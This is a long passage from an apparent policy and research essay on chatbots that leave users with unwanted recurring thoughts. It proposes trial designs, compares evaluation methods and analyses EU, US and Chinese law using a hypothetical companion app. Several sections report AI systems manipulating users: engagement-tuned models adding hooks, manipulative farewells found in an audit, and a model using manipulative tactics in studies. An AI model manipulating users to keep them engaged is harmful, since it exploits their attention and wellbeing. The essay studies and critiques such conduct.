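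The researchers would tune the model on session length or return visits, as a company might, and check on separate volunteers that engagement went up. Otherwise a negative result could mean that the tuning had failed. Kirk and colleagues similarly tested their warm and cold chatbots on 297 people before their main trial, and these people confirmed that the warmth changed as intended and that the replies stayed coherent. Attachment in the main trial peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so it would be wise to test several strengths of tuning, not only the most extreme.

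This study would address accidental harm. To learn what a malicious user could achieve, researchers would have to train a model directly on reports of recurring thoughts, which is hard to justify unless the content is pleasant.

People think about sleep, money and their friends anyway, so the researchers should also assign each person's conversation topic at random. Suppose 6% of the thoughts reported by people who discussed sleep are about sleep, but only 4% of the thoughts reported by people who discussed money are. Only the extra two percentage points can be due to the conversation.

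Over the next five days, participants would get five phone prompts a day asking what was on their minds just before the prompt. The question would not mention the chatbot or the subject. Coders who didn't know which group each participant was in would then decide which thoughts related to the text.

Sampling single moments avoids many memory errors, but it misses brief thoughts. If a thought comes back ten times a day for 30 seconds each time, it takes up five minutes of a 16-hour day, and a random signal has about a 0.5% chance of catching it. Twenty-five signals would catch it at least once in only about 12% of the people who have it. At each signal, researchers should therefore also ask whether any thought has kept coming back since the previous signal. Participants who say yes would describe the thought and answer six questions about it.

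| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Frequency | How many times has it come back since the last signal? |
| Duration | How long did it last each time, and over what period did it keep returning? |
| Wantedness | Were you glad to have the thought, indifferent, or would you rather not have had it? |
| Difficulty of dismissal | How hard was it to turn your attention to something else? |
| Distress | How upsetting was it? |
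| Interference | Did it disturb your sleep or what you were doing? |

### Deciding in advance what counts

With six measures on each of five days, researchers could make 30 comparisons between two groups. If the tuning had no effect and each comparison carried the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they would expect one or two "significant" differences by chance. Before collecting data, they should publish which outcome is their main one and the smallest difference they would take seriously. Liu and colleagues' proposals for studying recovery from stress similarly specify outcomes, time windows and bounds on the effects in advance.

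To test the middle version of the claim, a study could count participants as affected if an unwelcome thought about the text returned on at least three of the five days and disturbed their sleep or concentration at least once. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but fixing it in advance matters more than its exact value. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% of participants would take about 430 people per group, using the same formula as for the closing lines. Recruiting 600 per group would allow for dropouts.

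### Questions that bring on the thought

Asking about a thought can cause it. Liikkanen and Jakubowski cite a warning that asking people to describe their earworms may induce them. Floridou found similar rates with direct and indirect questions, which is reassuring, but her participants reported on a five-minute period. Twenty-five signals over five days could have a larger effect, even if none mentions the subject.

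Every group would get the same signals, so reminders that affect all groups equally would not bias the comparison. But the signals might revive a thought only in people who already have one, which would exaggerate a small but real effect of the tuning. To check for this, the researchers could send the signals to only a random half of each group and survey everyone on the last day, naming the text only in the last question. If the tuned model had about the same effect in both halves, the signals probably did not create it.

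The length of the diary form matters too. Liikkanen and Jakubowski describe two diary studies of earworms in which reported durations differed by up to a factor of four. Participants given the longer form reported longer earworms, possibly because they didn't bother to fill it in for brief ones. A study of chatbots should use the same short form throughout.

### Thoughts that return for good reasons

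The main outcome should count only unwelcome thoughts, because thinking about a chatbot's reply later can be harmless. Someone who asks for help with a job interview ought to be thinking about the answer the next day. A model tuned for engagement might also be more interesting or more useful, and people would then think about its replies more often without being harmed.

The test should count people with unwelcome returning thoughts as a share of everyone in the group, not just of those whose thoughts returned. Suppose 100 of 600 people have a returning thought after using the untuned model, and it is unwelcome for 20 of them. After using the tuned model, 300 of 600 do, and it is unwelcome for 45. More than twice as many people have been bothered, even though the unwelcome share of returning thoughts has fallen from 20% to 15%.

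An unwelcome thought can still be worth having if, for example, it gets someone to see a doctor about a symptom they had been ignoring. Asking people a month later whether they are glad they had the thought would identify some of these cases.

### A few people badly affected

Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. If six people in a group of 600 become 50 points more distressed on a 100-point scale and nobody else changes, the group's average rises by half a point. With an ordinary spread of scores, say a standard deviation of 20, chance alone would move the average by about 0.8 points, so nobody would notice the rise.

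Chatbot use does seem to be this uneven. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and found possible signs of emotional overreliance in 72 of them. Half of those 72 had four or fewer messages with such signs, but the average was 17 because five conversations contained 61% of the total. A study of recurring thoughts should report how many people passed the severe threshold and describe the worst-affected participants separately.

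Even if a test finds no severe cases, the model could still severely affect a small fraction of users. If that fraction is *p*, the chance of seeing no severe cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if a model severely affects one person in 200, a test of 600 people has about a 5% chance of finding no severe cases. Such a model would severely affect about 5,000 of a million users.

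To bring the limit down to one person in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 participants and no severe cases among them. Larger studies would include more people who had a terrible week for unrelated reasons, so researchers would have to compare the number of severe cases between groups.

The rule also assumes that the researchers hear from every participant. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and they excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days running. That is sensible for studying the effects of regular use, but in a search for rare harm it could remove the people the researchers most need to find, since someone upset by a chatbot may well stop using it. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of the people in their month-long trial, but the same rate in a group of 600 would leave 66 people unaccounted for, and researchers should phone them.

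### Consent, screening and stopping

Participants can leave the experiment whenever they like, but leaving would stop the signals and not the thought, and the consent form has to say so. A warning that a text may stick in the mind gives people a reason to watch for it, much as the story about the electric shock did in Merckelbach's experiment. The researchers could list returning thoughts with other possible after-effects, such as low mood, and use the same wording for every group. If clear consent still conflicts with clean data, consent should take priority, because the groups can still be compared if all of them have some extra thoughts.

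Akbulut and colleagues considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used invented funds and supplements and small sums of money. Afterwards they explained the deception in a video and in writing, and made participants pass a quiz about it. A similar debriefing would help with any thought that depends on a false belief, but it would help less with an image or a phrase and might bring it back.

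The researchers should screen out people with OCD, depression or a recent bereavement, and probably those who brood a lot. But those are the people most likely to be affected, and the limit of 0.5% would apply only to people who passed the screening. One compromise is to start with low-risk volunteers and admit people at moderate risk, under a clinician's supervision, only if the first results are mild. Ethical experiments may be unable to answer some questions about the most vulnerable users.

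Testing with pleasant or mildly annoying content would reduce the risk to all participants. It could show whether tuning makes thoughts return more often, which would provide most of the evidence needed for the first and fourth premises. It would be less useful for assessing harm, because the evidence is mixed on whether negative content comes back more often, and a study of cheerful content might underestimate the effects of distressing content.

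The researchers would also need stopping rules. For example, a clinician might call anyone who reported high distress two days in a row, and an independent board might pause the study after a single severe case. Fang and colleagues monitored daily use for extremes and found none, but a person's distress can rise even if they use the model for only five minutes a day. Follow-up should last at least a month and include people who left early. It should also offer help that suits the thought, such as an explanation for a troubling belief or a visual task for a troubling image.

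### What to publish

A successful study would produce a list of texts that stick in people's minds, and perhaps a model that can write more of them. Someone could misuse either one. Kran and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem with their collection of prompts. They released it and suggest using it to train models to avoid dark patterns, but someone could presumably use it to make models more manipulative.

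Publishing the method, the size of the effect and any negative results seems clearly worthwhile. Without negative results, the literature would have the same bias as the research on earworms, where failed attempts to induce them seem to go unreported. The most effective texts, the tuned model and the scoring system that trained it would save a malicious user most of the work, so the researchers could instead share these privately with others who want to repeat the study. Withholding them would do little to stop a large company, which could run the same tests on its own users, but it would hinder people who don't have that many readers to test on.

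General findings are less dangerous. Psychologists have already published the idea that abstract questions about one's failures prolong distress, and therapists need to know it. A finding that a chatbot can exploit this effect would mostly help people trying to prevent it.

### Cheaper substitutes

No company will run a week-long human study on every version of every model, so it will have to rely partly on cheaper tests.

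Tests with simulated users are the easiest to scale, and they don't expose anyone to distressing content. They can show what a model does in a long conversation, such as whether it answers the same anxious question thirty times. But the model may behave differently with real people. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial dialogues, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. Simulated users also can't show whether a thought would return to a real person the next day.

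Experts reading a reply can recognize risks that an automatic test has no category for. A clinician, for example, might notice that a chatbot had treated a passing violent thought as deeply revealing. But people judge memorability badly, so there is little reason to trust even an expert's prediction of which sentences will stick. Akbulut and colleagues consulted experts when choosing which manipulative tactics to track, and two of those tactics, appeals to fear and to guilt, were associated with less change in belief. The model may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that they backfire, but it does show how hard it is to infer an effect from a transcript.

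Automated searches for known patterns are fast and consistent. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, open models detected 12 of 14 signs of overreliance reasonably well. One of the two signs they did not detect well was compulsive return, the sign most relevant to this subject. It occurred only once in the final data, and human coders agreed about it less than about any other sign for which the researchers could calculate agreement.

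When a pattern is rare, a larger share of a detector's alarms will also be false. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on sets in which one message in five was a real case. Suppose a detector finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of other messages. In such a set, about 92% of its alarms would be correct. If only one message in 1,000 were a real case, about 4% of its alarms would be correct. A search for known patterns also can't find new ones, which a good optimizer might produce.

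A study of real conversations can include the vulnerable people whom an experiment would exclude. To give users some privacy, Nguyen and colleagues used only chats that people had agreed to donate, ran the analysis on their own machines and paraphrased the quotations. But only 167 of the 303 users in the original survey agreed to donate, and they may differ from the rest. Of the 63 people whose chats had usable dates, half had histories spanning less than about two and a half hours, too short to show what happened the next day.

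A company has much longer records, but searching them would still miss people who never mention a returning thought, and couldn't show whether the chatbot had caused it. To test causation, companies could randomly assign users to different versions of a model, since they can already give different users different versions. If they also asked a sample of consenting users an open question the next day about what had been on their minds, they would have a simpler version of the full study, with enough people to look for rare cases.

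## What could be restricted, and on what grounds

Evidence that people kept thinking about a model's replies for days would not by itself justify restricting the model. Songwriters, preachers and advertisers want their words to stay in people's minds, and a novel about the death of a child may stay with a reader longer than anything in the experiments on recurring thoughts. Hardly anyone thinks such works are wrong for that alone, so a restriction on AI output needs some further reason.

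### Possible grounds

Harm is the most obvious ground for restriction. If a text makes people lose weeks of sleep and its maker knows this, it hardly matters whether a person or a model wrote it. But a newspaper report that the local water is contaminated will also keep people awake, and it should, because it tells them something they need to know. A hook at the end of a chat may give them only a reason to come back. Regulators weigh harm against benefit this way for ordinary products, but the approach works less well for ideas, since few people would want an official to decide whether a novel was worth the distress it caused.

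Lack of consent is another possible ground. People who buy a horror novel know roughly what they are getting, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to be left with a troubling question. Supermarket music also causes plenty of earworms without anyone's consent, but that seems acceptable because an earworm does so little harm, which suggests that consent matters more as the likely harm grows. Accepting a clause in the terms of service would be weak consent, because users can't tell in advance which replies will bother them.

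One possible ground for restriction is manipulation, which many philosophers define as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Unlike an argument, a hook can work whether or not people think it deserves their attention. Writing about autonomy in *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) similarly argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from engagement-based business models, and that companies' greater power and information make such designs possible. But bypassing reason can't be wrong in itself, since a rhyme can help a child remember a safety rule without giving any argument for it. According to WSGR Data Advisor, EU law even allows a language-learning program to use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and respects the user's autonomy. The technique seems acceptable because the learner chose the goal. Manipulation also doesn't describe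 rumination well, because people who go over a doubt for the tenth time are using their reason, though excessively.

Intent clearly matters when someone steers a model to torment a former partner. It is a less useful test for companies, because optimization can produce a harmful pattern that nobody intended, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. Requiring intent would also reward companies for not investigating. A better test would be what a company knew or could reasonably have foreseen.

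The experiments give some support to restricting outputs that target vulnerable people, since habitual brooders had far more returning thoughts than other people. But a charity that writes for the bereaved and a chatbot designed to help with OCD also target vulnerable people, so the objection has to be to exploiting a vulnerability rather than identifying it. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a company needs much the same information to protect brooders as to exploit them.

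A chatbot may differ most from a preacher in scale and personalization, since a preacher speaks to one congregation and gives everyone the same sermon. A hit song reaches more people than most chatbots, and a close friend knows far more about someone than an app does, but a chatbot can reach many people and tailor what it says to each of them. Scale also makes rare harms matter more. If a text severely affects one person in 10,000, a preacher with a congregation of 200 will probably never meet such a person, but a service with a million users will have about a hundred. Personalization is a weaker ground for restriction than scale for now, because nobody has shown how much it adds to recurring thoughts.

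None of these grounds seems sufficient alone. The best case for restriction combines several: serious harm that the company could foresee, caused by a feature that users did not choose and that mainly serves the company. A restriction limited to such cases would not cover novels, sermons or honest bad news.

### Freedom of thought and mental integrity

Some lawyers would base restrictions on the human right to freedom of thought, which is protected by Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments may limit how people act on their beliefs, but not their freedom to hold them. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, argued that the right also protects people from having their thoughts impermissibly altered.

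The inner right to freedom of thought is absolute, so a court could not weigh it against anything else. If every unwanted recurring thought infringed it, an advertising jingle stuck in someone's head would violate human rights, whatever its benefits. The right therefore makes sense only with a high threshold, such as coercion or a takeover of someone's thinking that they can't resist. The strong version of the claim, in which most readers suffer for weeks, might meet that threshold, but a few evenings of distress would not.

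Mental integrity may be a more suitable ground. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already guarantees respect for it, and the European Court of Human Rights treats psychological integrity as part of private life, which the court can balance against other interests. In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a more specific right, with brain technology in mind. On their definition, a threat to mental integrity must directly access and manipulate neural signals, do so without consent, and cause harm. A chatbot's text could cause harm without consent, but it reaches the brain only through reading, so it doesn't directly access neural signals. Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel similarly distinguish direct interventions in the brain from things people see and hear, which they usually have more control over.

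Dropping the first condition would bring chatbots within the right, but it would also bring in upsetting books and quarrels between spouses. The level of harm would then be the only basis for excluding those books and quarrels. One could instead ask whether the person had a realistic chance to turn away, but that doesn't help much with a thought, which may return long after the person closes the app.

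Free expression weighs against a broad right of this kind. The European Court of Human Rights has held since 1976 that freedom of expression covers ideas that offend, shock or disturb. Users also have a right to receive information, including from a machine. US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a case, that Character.AI's output was speech. A ban on text that causes lasting distress would be hard to defend anywhere, since it would cover testimony about war crimes. A rule about how an app behaves when someone tries to leave is much easier to justify, because it doesn't suppress any ideas.

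### One invented app under the law

A hypothetical companion app for adults is trained to increase return visits. When a user says goodnight, the app asks a personal question based on what the user has just said and suggests discussing it tomorrow. Most users like this or ignore it, but one user, Nadia, lies awake over the questions several nights a week.

Article 5 of the AI Act is the only EU rule already in force that is aimed at manipulation by AI. As quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, it bans systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. According to DLA Piper (2025), the technique must also appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, cause them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, and be reasonably likely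 to cause significant harm. Penalties can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

The ban probably doesn't apply if Nadia only lies awake, however bad she feels, because nothing has distorted her behaviour. If she opens the app at two in the morning to answer the question, her behaviour has changed, but a regulator would still have to show that the question impaired her decision and that the harm was significant. A few short nights probably wouldn't be enough, but months of insomnia might be.

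The company may not escape the ban by arguing that it never meant to manipulate anyone. The Commission's guidelines do not require human intent to deceive, according to DLA Piper, and the article covers effects as well as aims. However, Freshfields notes that merely incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. The guidelines' own example of manipulation is a system that plays sounds or shows images that make people more anxious, and even there the anxiety matters because it influences what they do.

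A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that this ban too requires distorted behaviour and likely significant harm. Nadia might count as disabled if she has severe OCD, but it is doubtful that the ban would cover her if she is only lonely or prone to brooding.

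Two recent European Commission proposals, neither of them law yet, come closer to addressing the app's design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The first is the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November. Its explanatory memorandum mentions risks to consumers' mental wellbeing as well as their money. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise to distort their economic behaviour. Unlike a similar rule in the existing Digital Services Act, it would apply to every trader with an online interface, not only to platforms, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act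 and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Nadia's return the evening after the goodnight question would therefore count even if she never paid anything, but her sleepless night would not.

The proposal would also blacklist ten practices as unfair in all circumstances, including repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision and sending fake notifications that someone has contacted them. The app in this example would probably fall outside the list, because it accepts the goodbye and only adds a question.

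Article 17 fits better. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would require companies to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, including those whose effect a company could reasonably have foreseen. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leaked draft, adds that this covers AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep people interacting. The company would then have to give Nadia a setting to turn off the goodnight questions.

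An off switch helps only people who realize what is bothering them. Nadia might blame her job for the bad nights, and Shi and colleagues found that people often miss the milder forms of manipulation. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission rejected this partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. People who answer such consultations aren't typical users, but the default setting probably matters more than having a switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, also worries that companies could use the switch to defend designs that are still manipulative.

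Nadia's state of mind might matter more under this proposal than under the AI Act. Sibony and colleagues welcome the fact that the proposal recognizes personal circumstances as a source of vulnerability. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes wording that requires a misfortune or circumstance serious enough "to impair the consumer's judgment". A habit of brooding probably wouldn't qualify, though a recent bereavement could.

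The Digital Fairness Act may also change substantially before it takes effect. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not taken positions on it, and the rules would apply only a year after entering into force. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, reports that a separate enforcement reform could bring fines of up to 6% of annual global turnover.

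The second proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, would apply if the app were accessible to minors. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also couldn't reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The app could still ask a teenager its question at bedtime, since that draws only on the current chat, unless a regulator decided that the habit was likely to create dependency. It couldn't bring the question up again the next day. That might make returning less tempting, or it might leave the teenager with a question that the app can't follow up on.

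American law has focused on other dangers. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion apps to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and also requires reminders at least every three hours for minors to take a break. If the app met these requirements, neither law would stop it from asking Nadia its question. Legislators removed a clause from an earlier version of the California bill that would have required reasonable steps to prevent companion chatbots from encouraging more engagement. That clause would have covered the app much more directly.

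At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission has general authority to act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. Under the commission's 1980 policy statement, emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. So a regulator would have an easier case if Nadia had bought a subscription because of the questions than if she had only lost sleep.

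China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI companions. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required an app to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. Under that wording, a regulator could object to the goodnight question itself, without proving that it had changed what Nadia did or how she slept.

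### What developers promise

Developers' published policies partly fill the gap, though users can't enforce them as they could a law. In an August 2025 post about its aims for ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. That is reasonable for a tool, but return visits are also the measure used to train Nadia's app.

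In January 2026, Anthropic published a document on how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is, and doesn't want people to come back out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses. This standard would rule out the goodnight question if it served only to bring Nadia back. A model can still fall short of the standard, and the document doesn't show how often that happens.

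Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework in September 2025. The new category covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Like the AI Act, it would probably not cover a reply that only made people miserable.

### Narrower remedies

Companies could stop training on session length and return visits. The closest evidence comes from the simulation by Williams and colleagues and OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o. Both involved training on approval rather than session length, so a ban on the two engagement measures alone would not have prevented either problem. Companies would also lose some useful information, because people return to things that help them. Outsiders would need an audit to see what a company trains on. Roeingh points out that the KIDS Act's article on companions does not expressly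 address training, so it leaves out the process most likely to produce the behaviour.

Ending conversations cleanly is easier to check, since anyone can say goodbye to an app and read the reply, and it is also easy to build. De Freitas and colleagues detected farewells with a list of 60 common expressions, including abbreviations and misspellings, and manual checks confirmed that this method was highly accurate. Flourish, the only app in their audit with no manipulative farewells, is a public benefit corporation and was the only one without premium add-ons. This is consistent with the idea that commercial incentives produce manipulative farewells, though one app can't prove it.

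Users would lose little, since they were trying to leave anyway. Companies would lose some engagement, so they have little reason to make the change voluntarily. The rule would not affect most conversations, because they end without a farewell. It would also need an exception for emergencies. If someone who has been talking about suicide says goodbye, the chatbot should not simply wish them a good night. And when something important is unresolved, helping the user settle on a next step would be kinder than saying nothing.

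Noticing repeated requests for reassurance is harder. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline to answer questions that a person keeps asking, or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. Asking users whether they have OCD would not be a good substitute, because many who have it may not know. She cites estimates that 2.3% of Americans have OCD at some point in their lives and that up to 75% of cases are undetected.

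Refusing to answer a repeated question could hurt people who have good reason to ask again. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same health question for a third time, and 100 of them are caught in a reassurance loop. The other 900 may have misunderstood the answer or noticed a new symptom, and a refusal would fail all of them. It could also endanger some of the 100. One person in Barkhuff's sample wrote that they had turned to AI during a spiral because they feared they might hurt themselves without reassurance. A time limit has similar problems, since it would interrupt someone writing a thesis but miss someone who seeks reassurance in two-minute sessions all day.

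When a user repeats a question, changing the answer seems better than withholding one. The chatbot could point out that it has already answered, ask whether anything is new, and explain that another answer may bring only brief relief. It should always respond to a new symptom or a sign of danger. Therapists have good reasons to expect this approach to help, but no trial cited here has tested it. A chatbot that sounds like a therapist might also annoy people who only wanted a fact repeated.

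Limits for minors have wide political support, but there is little evidence on recurring thoughts in particular, because the main chatbot trials studied adults. The simplest limit is on access. Shortly before the KIDS Act appeared, *Restricțiile pe care le va propune Comisia Europeană* (Ionescu, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to restrict under-15s' access to AI chatbots and social networks. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s. Such limits would protect some children, but they require age checks and shut out teenagers who have nobody else to talk to.

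The KIDS Act's limit on memory is more targeted, but it conflicts with another remedy, detecting repeated requests for reassurance. Forgetting each conversation prevents a chatbot from building a profile of a child's worries, but also from detecting that the child has asked the same anxious question every night for a week. Roeingh gives a more serious example, in which the chatbot forgets that a child disclosed suicidal thoughts the evening before. The proposal's safety exception should cover that disclosure, but it is less clear that it covers repeated requests for reassurance. Roeingh also doubts that providers can tell in advance where attachment becomes dependency, particularly when the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

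Companies could also have to report serious incidents, as airlines do. This would help most with rare harms, which even a large experiment can miss. The Danish patient records suggest that clinicians can detect such harms, but they don't show how common the harms are. From July 2027, California will require companion apps to report each year on how they deal with suicidal thoughts. Recurring thoughts would need their own reporting category, and clinics would have to ask about them. The KIDS Act would exempt small companies from monitoring their products after release, so harms from those products may go unnoticed, even though a small company's companion app may be just as upsetting as a large one's. The main drawback of reporting is the risk to privacy. People confide in chatbots partly because they think nobody else will read the conversation, and some people in Barkhuff's sample were already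 distressed at the thought that somebody might. Reports should therefore come from the user, or from a clinician with the user's agreement, and leave out the transcript unless the user chooses to include it.
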